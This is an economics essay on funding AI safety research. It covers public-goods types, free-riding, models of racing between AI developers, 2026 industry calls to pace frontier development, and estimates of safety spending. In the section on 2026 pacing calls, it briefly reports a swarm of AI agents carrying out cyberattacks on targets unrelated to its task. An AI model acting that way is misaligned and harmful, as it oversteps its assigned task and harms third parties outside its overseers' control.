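A funder can reduce crowding out by choosing research that no current contributor would have paid for. It can also offer its money as a match. Suppose the foundation offers A its $3 billion this way, adding 30 cents to every dollar that A spends. Each dollar from A now buys $1.30 of research, so A spends until 1.3 × 10/*G* = 1, which brings the total to $13 billion. A still pays $10 billion, and the foundation's $3 billion is all additional. The match works because it makes research cheaper for A, whereas an unconditional gift only gives A money. But the money for the match must come from outside the group of contributors. In the lecture notes' model, a subsidy that a government finances by taxing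 the contributors has no effect, because every dollar of subsidy leaves the government a dollar less to spend on the good directly.

### Whose effort decides the result

The example so far assumes that a unit of research is equally useful whoever pays for it. This is true of some goods, but not of the best-shot and weakest-link goods that the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) later analysed both types, along with cases in between. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* built its account of global public goods around similar distinctions.

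Suppose five countries make efforts of 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The supply of the good depends on how those efforts combine.

| Kind of good | What decides supply | Supply | Supply if 3 more units of effort go where they help most | AI safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Total effort | 19 | 22 | Measuring the risks of many systems |
| Best-shot | Largest single effort | 8 | 11 | A breakthrough in alignment |
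| Weakest-link | Smallest single effort | 1 | 3 | Security against theft, and adoption of safeguards |

For a summation good, it makes no difference which country contributes the three extra units. For a best-shot good, all three should go to the country already at 8, and the other countries' 11 units achieve nothing. For a weakest-link good, extra units would be wasted on the leading country, so two should go to the country at 1 and the third to the country at 2, which brings both up to 3.

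Measuring risks is a summation good because there are many systems, languages and uses to test, and each team can cover some of them. This no longer holds if the teams repeat one another's work. An alignment breakthrough is a best-shot good because one country's success is enough for everyone if it publishes the method. Blomquist and colleagues suggest advances in formal verification as a possible example. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification. Security is close to a pure weakest-link good if several companies hold equally dangerous models, since a thief will target the company with the poorest protection.

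Adopting safeguards is a milder case. Suppose that each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that a new safeguard cuts this to 0.1%. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% if no company adopts the safeguard, 2.4% if four do and 0.5% if all five do. The four adoptions are well worthwhile, but the company that refuses accounts for most of the remaining risk.

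Economists call such goods weaker-link. Cornes and Hartley represent the whole range with one formula:

*G* = (*w*₁*g*₁^*ρ* + *w*₂*g*₂^*ρ* + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *g* is a country's effort, *w* is the weight of that effort and *ρ* determines the kind of public good. At *ρ* = 1, the efforts add up according to their weights. As *ρ* falls below 1, the lowest efforts matter more, until only the smallest counts, and as it rises above 1, the highest matter more. With five efforts weighted at one-fifth each and *ρ* = −1, raising the lowest from 1 to 2 adds more than 40 times as much as raising the highest from 8 to 9.

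### How each kind of good changes free-riding

If the research in the example of countries A to E is a best-shot good, with the same values of *b* and the same price of $1 billion a unit, the best result still takes 20 units, but one country must do all of them. A funds 10 units if it expects nobody else to act, but does better to wait if it expects B to act. B would fund 6 units, which are worth $17.9 billion to A at no cost, whereas paying for 10 units itself would leave A with $13.0 billion after costs. So the outcome could be 10 units from A or 6 from B, and each would prefer the other to fund the research. The loss compared with the best result is $3.9 billion if A pays and $10.1 billion if B does.

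Now suppose that it is a weakest-link good, so that each country has to reach a given level itself and five countries at level 1 spend $5 billion in total. Nobody can free-ride, because a country that does nothing reduces the supply to zero for everyone, including itself. The supply is still too low, because countries D and E don't think it worth going beyond level 1, and the others gain nothing by going further without them. The best level for the group is 4, and stopping at 1 costs the group $12.7 billion.

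If all five countries had a *b* of 4, each would be willing to go to level 4, which is also the best level for the group. But they would still need to trust each other, because a country that expects another to stop at level 2 will stop there too. Cornes and Hartley show that countries can settle at any level up to the lowest one that any of them wants.

When the countries differ, A has a good reason to pay the shares of D and E. Raising the supply from level 1 to level 2 is worth $6.9 billion to A, and it would cost A $1 billion for its own share and $2 billion for theirs. B and C would gain enough to pay their own shares. A wealthy country that pays for security or monitoring in a poorer one may be acting entirely in its own interest.

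### Why several teams should attempt a breakthrough

Only the largest effort counts for a best-shot good, but this doesn't justify putting all the money into one research team, because nobody knows in advance which team will succeed.

Suppose five teams try different approaches to an alignment problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. Giving the whole budget to a single team would be better only if the extra money raised that team's chance of success above 67%.

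Each additional team helps less than the one before it. The chance of success is 20% with one team, 36% with two, 49% with three and 59% with four. If a breakthrough would be worth $10 billion to all countries combined and each team costs $1 billion, the fourth team adds just over $1 billion in expected value and the fifth only $0.8 billion, so the countries should fund four. A country that receives half of the benefit would fund one team at most, because its share of the expected value is $1 billion from the first team, which only covers the cost, and $0.8 billion from the second. Free-riding therefore reduces the number of approaches tried.

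These figures depend on the teams being independent. If all five pursue the same idea, they all fail if it is wrong, and the chance of success stays at 20%. Five national programmes that hire from the same universities and read the same papers may amount to fewer than five independent attempts. A funder gains more from supporting a different approach than from adding another country's programme to the same one.

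### When a discovery goes unused

A breakthrough may prevent little harm if nobody uses it. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796. The discovery was a best-shot public good, but eradication was a weakest-link one, and smallpox survived until the 1970s because vaccination had not reached everyone who could spread it.

An alignment method could run into the same problem. A company may leave out a free method because it lacks the staff to apply it or finds that the method slows its product down. In the earlier illustration with five companies, one company that declined to adopt the safeguard kept the yearly risk of disaster nearly five times as high as it needed to be, and more spending on discovery would not have reduced that risk.

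A research programme can lower this barrier by paying for the work that makes a method cheap to use, such as software, instructions and tests on several companies' models. Blomquist and colleagues' related recommendation for best-shot goods is to concentrate resources on key technical problems while ensuring that the solutions can reach every country. If a company can adopt a safeguard but chooses not to, a government would have to require it, because research funding is not suited to that problem.

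### What people do in laboratory games

Economists test these predictions with public goods games, in which people play for small sums of real money. In a typical design, four players receive 20 tokens each. They can keep their tokens or put them into a common pot, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends with 20. If one player keeps everything and the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

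Traditional theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing, but *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) begins from the observation that people free-ride far less than this. Players commonly start by giving around half of their tokens and give less as the rounds go on, so generosity in the first round is a poor guide to a programme that must last for years.

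Harrison and Hirshleifer suspected that the kind of good was part of the explanation, since many real public goods do not depend on a simple sum of contributions. They ran games of all three kinds in which players moved in turn. The results strongly supported the theory, which predicts the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

Other experiments on weakest-link goods have had less encouraging results. Hirshleifer expected players to settle on the best level that all of them were willing to support, but Cornes and Hartley report that experiments have not confirmed this. The order of play may explain some of the difference. A player who moves second can see what the first has done and match it, whereas players who choose at the same time have to guess, and a single player who expects little from the others can lower the level for everyone. If this explanation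 is right, countries should find it easier to raise their security standards together when each can check what the others have already done.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a test of Warr's result. The experimenters redistributed income within groups without warning, making incomes more equal in some groups and less equal in others, and compared these groups with ones they had left alone. As Warr had predicted, each group's total contribution did not change, but individual players adjusted their contributions by less than the theory implies.

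When money moves between two contributors, the one who gains raises their contribution too little and the one who loses cuts theirs too little, so the two errors can cancel out. When an outside foundation makes a gift, no one in the group loses money, so there is no second error to offset the first. If governments respond as weakly as these players did, they will cut their own spending by less than the gift, and some of the money will pay for additional research.

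Governments could free-ride more or less than players in a laboratory do. They can negotiate, sign treaties and put pressure on one another, which the players in many of these games cannot do. But officials have to justify to people at home how they spend taxpayers' money, so the goodwill that leads a student to share a few tokens may have little influence on them. The countries that matter for AI are also much less equal than the members of a typical experimental group.

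There is less evidence from real countries. Lawford-Smith notes in *Preventing Deterioration in International Cooperation For Global Justice* that groups of states often cooperate, but that data on cooperation between most or all states are fairly limited. The NATO figures reflect actual government spending and are consistent with the theory, but they cover a single year and a military alliance facing a common enemy. The laboratory results are better evidence of how the kind of good changes people's behaviour than of how much any particular government would pay.

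## Allowing for competition between firms and between states

The free-riding calculation includes only the financial cost of safety research. But for a company or country trying to stay ahead, safety work can also take time that a rival may use to overtake it. Racing means doing less safety work than one would like for fear of losing ground. A free-rider welcomes others' safety work because it saves money, whereas a racer may have plenty of money for safety, and even a finished method, but be afraid to stop and use it.

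### What a shared fund can fix

The next two tables use illustrative numbers in billions of dollars, with A's result first in each cell. In the free-riding table, two countries each decide whether to pay for a research project that costs $6 billion and is worth $4 billion to each.

| Free-riding | B pays for a project | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for a project** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

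A is $2 billion better off not paying, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so neither project happens. If the two countries instead join a fund that splits every bill equally, each project costs A $3 billion and brings it $4 billion. A then wants both projects to go ahead, and so does B.

In the racing table, two firms each decide whether to spend six months testing a new system before releasing it. The market is worth $10 billion, which they split equally if they release together. A firm that rushes while the other tests gets $9 billion of it. Each rushed release costs both firms $1 billion in expected harm.

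| Racing | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gains $3 billion by rushing. Suppose a fund pays for research that halves the harm from a rushed release. If both firms rush, each ends up with $4 billion instead of $3 billion, so the research had some value. But the gain from rushing grows to $3.5 billion, because rushing is less dangerous and testing is as slow as before.

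Both tables show what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if they cooperated. They differ in what each side gives up by cooperating. Someone else can cover the money spent on research, but a grant cannot restore a lead lost in the race. A government could change the firms' choice in the racing table by fining a firm more than $3 billion for skipping the tests. Research could also change that choice, but only if it made the tests so quick that firms no longer feared the delay.

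### Cutting safety to win

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI system first. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winning team's system causes a disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

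In the model, how much safety a team will sacrifice depends on its enmity, *e*, which is how badly it wants its rivals not to win. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. The follower prefers this to losing when

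*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

So the leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it keeps safety at 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. Reducing the lead to 0.1 at full enmity raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

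Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can raise the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close can work out exactly how much safety to cut, while a team without that knowledge may take more precautions than it needs to. This complicates the case for making companies more open.

This result depends on each team making its decision once and for all, an assumption that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A team can't slow down when it sees a rival slow down, or speed up again if the rival cheats. Real companies make such decisions every few months. The model also assumes that any increase in safety reduces speed, which is too pessimistic about research that makes a system both safer and more useful.

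### When a safer method leads to more risk

Robert Trager, a political scientist, has worked with several co-authors on the trade-off between safety and performance. Some of their papers vary the assumptions about what competitors know. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Emery-Xu and co-authors (2024) studied safety investment when developers are unsure of one another's abilities, and Stafford and co-authors (2022) studied a race in which developers can learn more about a risky technology by waiting. Trager's group has also asked whether cheaper safety could lead developers to take more risk, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

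Competition could cancel the whole benefit of a safety method, as a simple model shows. Two firms each choose how far to push capability, *x*. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the combined total, and the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−*k* × total), where *k* is the danger in each unit of capability. A disaster leaves both firms with nothing. Each firm does best at *x* = 1/(2*k*), so the total is 1/*k* and the chance of disaster is about 63%, whatever the value of *k*. A safety method that halves *k* makes both firms push twice as far, so the chance of disaster stays the same.

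Safety research can also increase the overall risk of disaster. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that two firms each earn $50 million from their present systems. Either could release a far more powerful system and take the whole $100 million market, but each release has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. If a firm expects its rival to hold back, its expected earnings from a release are only $40 million, so it holds back too. If a publicly funded safety method then cuts the chance of disaster to 20% per release, releasing alone is worth $80 million. Both firms therefore release, and the chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to 36%.

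If both firms had already been releasing, though, the same method would have cut the chance of disaster from 84% to 36%. When developers are already going as fast as they can, nearly all the benefit of a safer method goes to reducing risk. But if the danger has been holding them back, a funder should expect them to use some of the benefit to go faster, and should ask governments to set release conditions before the method is ready.

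### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that racers will not slow down as the stakes rise, even if a disaster would ruin everyone, including the winner. In this model, two players choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both.

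Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of failure is 30% and each player loses 300 in the event of ruin. These numbers are illustrative, and in the real model the value of the prize can also change over time.

- Deploying first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20.
- Coming second is worth 0 − 0.3 × 300 = −90.

Both results are bad, but deploying first is better by 70. If the cost of ruin rises to 1,000, the results become −230 and −300. The difference is still 70 because the cost of ruin appears in both results and cancels out. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as that cost rises.

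The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy regardless of what the player does. If there is some chance that it won't, waiting may avoid the disaster. In the example, a player should wait if it thinks the rival is less than 22% likely to deploy when ruin is set at 300, or less than 77% likely when ruin is set at 1,000. So when there is real doubt about whether the rival will deploy, a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting.

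Tan discusses a more hopeful study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which found that restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan explains the difference by saying that they describe players who have yet to start racing, whereas in Tan's model the race is already under way. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a race can stop once it has started, which a government would want to know.

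Tan suggests two remedies. Liability would make unsafe deployment more expensive, and prize-sharing would require the winner to give part of its gains to others. In the example, equal sharing would remove any advantage from being first. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce liability after the worst disasters but thinks the threat of it would still deter unsafe deployment.

### When two firms slow down by themselves

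In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each adjust their speed of development at any moment, from zero to a maximum. Safety, which includes both research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady speed that neither firm controls. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is beyond the level that safety has reached, and the risk may grow with the gap.

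Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. When the two are level, call the yearly growth in profit from racing together *m*, and let *g* be the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Pacing, which here means advancing only as fast as safety does, gives profit growth of *gm*. Both firms do better by pacing than by racing when the yearly hazard from racing is more than

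(1 − *g*) × *m*

If racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety moves at half the maximum speed, the threshold is 5% a year. For a risk that rises over time, the model uses a single equivalent figure.

That both would gain from pacing does not mean they will do it. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone, and find three cases:

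| Risk of disaster | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Low | Racing only |
| Intermediate | Racing or pacing |
| High | Pacing, while racing together is no longer stable |

In the intermediate case, expectations determine the outcome, so a public commitment or a credible inspection could move two firms from racing to pacing without changing their profits. Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain, so a shared research fund can discourage racing somewhat, even though it cannot compensate a firm for falling behind. But Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

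Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can develop a system in secret for months, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. This is the opposite of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result on information, because firms in the newer model can react. Openness about capabilities is therefore more likely to help if companies can respond to what they learn, for example through an agreement that lapses when one side breaks it.

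In the model, only the most advanced system creates danger, so a reckless company in second place adds no risk until it catches up. This optimistic assumption is doubtful given open-weight models and several companies near the front. The assumption that firms care only about their own profits is pessimistic, because owners who also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to slow down.

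### Competition that improves safety

Competition can also push companies to do more about safety. In addition to the underinvestment by a model's supplier discussed earlier, Tsoy studied the businesses that buy access to the model, such as a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages the agency's reputation. Each agency can reduce such errors by training the model further on its own data.

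The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because part of what an agency gains from a safer chatbot is sales taken from its competitors. Suppose two agencies each make $50,000, and either can spend $5,000 on safety to win $10,000 of profit from the other. Both spend it, the gains cancel, and each is left with $45,000. Their shareholders would have preferred that neither spend the money, but customers get two safer chatbots.

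The same market can have too little safety work at the top of the supply chain and plenty at the bottom. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment at either level, although a strict minimum lowers profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

These results apply to common errors that more training data can reduce, not to catastrophes. They give reason to doubt that competition always makes AI less safe. Races are dangerous when competitors are trying to be first and most of the harm from haste would fall on other people or might never happen.

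### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed three steps:

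1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check what it is doing.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

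Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but that step does not by itself require the company to slow down. The limits on speed come in the second and third steps, which depend on others. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That condition is about competitive position, so more money for safety research would not meet it.

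Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort on the tools needed for pacing. Critics explained the companies' enthusiasm differently. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

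Karpf has a point, because a limit that binds everyone also protects whoever is ahead. But a leader's wish to slow down is not suspicious in itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a purely selfish leader may pause while its rival keeps racing, because it has profits to lose in a disaster and has time to wait. Amodei's wish for limits that would preserve the lead is more revealing, since the leader in the model lets its lead shrink.

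In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also defended what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practices oblige others to follow. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. The mechanism resembles Tsoy's competing agencies, with recruits instead of customers. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, and he concedes that staying in front also speeds up the field.

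OpenAI's proposal came next, on 30 November. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

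*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, and that common rules would let each laboratory know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. It proposed setting the thresholds for shared safety checks partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and partly by other tests. The exact threshold and how a developer would pass the check were still undecided.

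The pause is better evidence than the essays because it required a sacrifice. It counts against the strictest reading of Tan's model, in which a racer never waits. Amodei's use of the swarm incident also counts against that reading, since Tan predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not deter anyone. Still, one pause and several statements of support fall short of companies accepting a limit that they could profit by ignoring.

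Another practical difficulty with the proposals is choosing what to measure. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure, but it covers only how well a model predicts text. Further training can make a model better at using tools or finishing long tasks without improving its predictions. If the other tests missed such gains, a company could stay under the limit while its models became more powerful, which would have the same effect as the hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Research on better measures would help every company that wants an agreement, but no single company has much reason to pay for it. Funding this research is one of the few ways a shared fund could address the race directly.

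### Would restraint be rational for the United States and China?

Martin and Kelly (2026), two law professors writing in *Just Security*, argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The next day's sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that governments can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The argument needs both parts, because a state can't rely on restraint that nobody can check.

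In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Both outcomes are stable, but the stag is better for both. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because both powers would then get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, focus instead on restraint in how a country would use powerful AI. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use it to threaten others, since a frightened adversary might attack first.

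The case against starts from the same stag hunt. A hunter who waits for the stag goes hungry if the other chases a rabbit, and a country that holds back while its rival secretly continues could lose far more. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) states that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

How confident a country must be that the other side will hold back depends on how much it would lose if the other side cheated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 5 to a country, racing alone 4, racing together −2, and holding back while the other races −10. Mutual restraint is the best result, but the country should hold back only if it is at least 89% sure that the other side will too. If inspections caught cheating early enough to reduce the loss from −10 to −4, 67% would be enough.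 ABC News, in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), described two governments that each regard the other as the problem. Such governments are unlikely to start anywhere near 89%.

The two sides would also have to agree on where to stop. An equal freeze keeps the leader ahead, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. But Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On those terms, the two countries disagree about what counts as restraint, and better inspection would not settle that.

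Martin and Kelly are probably right that both countries would be better off if both held back. But the objection about confidence is stronger than the game theory, because it determines what a government does this year. It is also a reason to keep safety research separate from any agreement on speed, so that joint research can begin without one. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) takes this position, arguing that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing its own development.

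### Telling free-riding from racing

An official who sees too little safety work can look for the following signs.

| What to look at | If the party is free-riding | If the party is racing |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider offers to pay the full cost of the work | It accepts, and the work goes ahead | It declines or delays, because the work would hold up a release |
| Someone publishes a good safety method | It adopts the method | It leaves the method unused, or applies it after release |
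| A rival does more safety work | It cuts its own safety budget | It uses the rival's delay to get ahead |
| Its conditions for doing more | Others share the bill | Rivals accept the same limits, and someone checks |
| What its safety staff lack | Money and computing power | Time before the deadline |

Offering to pay is the best test because the response is hard to fake. If a company blames its competitors only to avoid the expense, it should accept when somebody else offers to cover it. OpenAI's complaint that its pause hurt it competitively fits the racing column. A small country that welcomes other countries' test results but has no testing budget fits the free-riding column.

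Many cases will show both sets of signs. A developer might refuse to pay for a new monitoring tool and then, once a fund has built it, refuse to delay a release to install it. The fund was still needed to build the tool, but the refusal to delay is a matter for a regulator.

Some parties will fit neither column. A government that turns down free help, ignores published methods and never asks what its rivals are doing may not believe the danger is serious. Neither a fund nor a treaty will change its behaviour much until it sees persuasive evidence.

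## Estimating how much is spent and how much would be justified

To judge whether AI safety research is underfunded, an official needs estimates of what the world spends on it and of what would be worth spending. Neither estimate can be precise, because funders publish what they have promised more often than what grantees have spent, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research reduces the danger from AI.

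### What to count

Funders rarely report spending on safety research separately from their other safety spending. Their totals usually include computer security, policy and training for newcomers, so estimates based on them overstate spending on research.

Multi-year grants can also distort estimates of annual spending. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest charitable funder in the field, reported recommending more than $70 million for the laboratory Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI over three. Counting the full amounts in 2026 would exaggerate that year's spending.

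The same dollar can also appear in several lists. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters of the research group, so their grant totals already include the money it received from them. Money given through advisers can also be counted twice. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million, across all causes, from donors other than its main funding partner, and those donors may list the same gifts. The simplest rule is to count money once, when it leaves the original donor.

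### Adding up the money for 2026

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, covers 13 funders. Their figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, the OpenAI Foundation for $250 million and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, for $200 million.

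Several of these numbers are uncertain. Longview's was a target on a web page that it has since taken down. The $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, is a maximum that also covers animal welfare. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants. If we count only what the 12 smaller funders had already raised or awarded, and use their 2025 giving where no firmer figure exists, their total falls from about $850 million to about $310 million.

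Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. If grantees spend each year's commitments evenly over three years, they will spend about $506 million of that money in 2026. A cautious estimate for all philanthropy is therefore about $0.8 billion.

Company spending is harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate, which covers only the week of 13–20 July. R&D World puts the company's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of the year. At that rate, if 6% of the whole budget went to safety, it would come to about $1.2 billion a year.

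The calculation treats the research budget as if it were all spent on computing. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to total effort. The true figure could well be higher.

There is little evidence on spending by the other companies. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page of rough estimates, puts safety work inside all frontier companies at $400–700 million in 2025, growing by 40–50% a year. Starting from $400 million, 40% growth gives about $0.6 billion for 2026. The high figure in the table, $3.5 billion, is based on the assumption that three companies each spend as much as Anthropic appears to spend.

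The same wiki page gives 2025 spending as $100–200 million for governments and $50–100 million for universities. The range for governments runs from no growth since then to a doubling. The range for universities starts at zero because grants counted in the other rows may already pay for all of their work.

| Source of money | Estimate for 2026 | Date of the evidence | Largest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
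| Philanthropy | $0.8–1.9 billion | September–November 2026 | How fast grantees spend what they receive |
| Frontier companies | $0.6–3.5 billion | 2025 for the low end, first half of 2026 for the high end | Only one company has published a share |
| Governments | $0.1–0.4 billion | 2025 | Many programmes announce totals for several years |
| Universities' own money | $0–0.1 billion | 2025 | Overlap with grants |
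| **Total** | **$1.5–5.9 billion** | | |

Excluding company spending, the range is $0.9–2.4 billion. This is a better guide to spending on public goods because company budgets include safeguards that developers do not share, although companies also publish useful research.

The table leaves out investment in safety start-ups, which *A genealogy of AI safety* puts at about $268 million. Investors expect a return on this money, which suggests that much of the work can pay for itself. The same analysis found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. If the table is roughly right, philanthropy has since become the larger source again.

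### Earlier estimates, and the money spent on AI itself

The online post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) estimated global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that that year, so the estimate missed some philanthropy and leaves no room for company or government spending. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $40 million from donors in the effective altruism movement in 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million in 2020.

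The apparent rise from $100 million to several billion comes partly from counting more kinds of money. Growth has still been fast. Coefficient Giving's commitments, measured the same way each year, have grown about sixfold in two years.

Spending on AI itself is far larger. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $19.5 billion a year on research and development, between 3 and 13 times the world's total spending on AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

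EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives a 10,000 to 1 ratio of capability to safety spending, which it attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. That ratio is no longer a fair comparison. It matches the page's comparison of more than $100 billion in company spending with about $10 million in public-sector safety research, and the second figure omits companies' own safety work and all philanthropy. Even an accurate ratio would not show how much safety research is worth buying, because that depends on the size of the danger and what research can do about it.

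### What a smaller risk is worth

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use about $10 million.

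Jones (2025) applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP.

The $100,000 is what each person would pay to remove the whole risk. If research removes only part of it, the value to each person is $10 million × the risk × the share removed.

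| Risk of death from AI | Research removes 1% of the risk | Research removes 10% | Research removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

The United States has about 340 million people. A programme that cut a 1% risk of death to 0.99% would be worth $1,000 to each of them, or $340 billion in total. Ten years of spending at the top of the 2026 range would cost $59 billion. By the same method, the benefit to Americans alone would match that cost if the spending lowered their risk of death by 0.0017 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 58,000. Passing this break-even test shows that a programme is worth having, but it does not show how large the programme should be.

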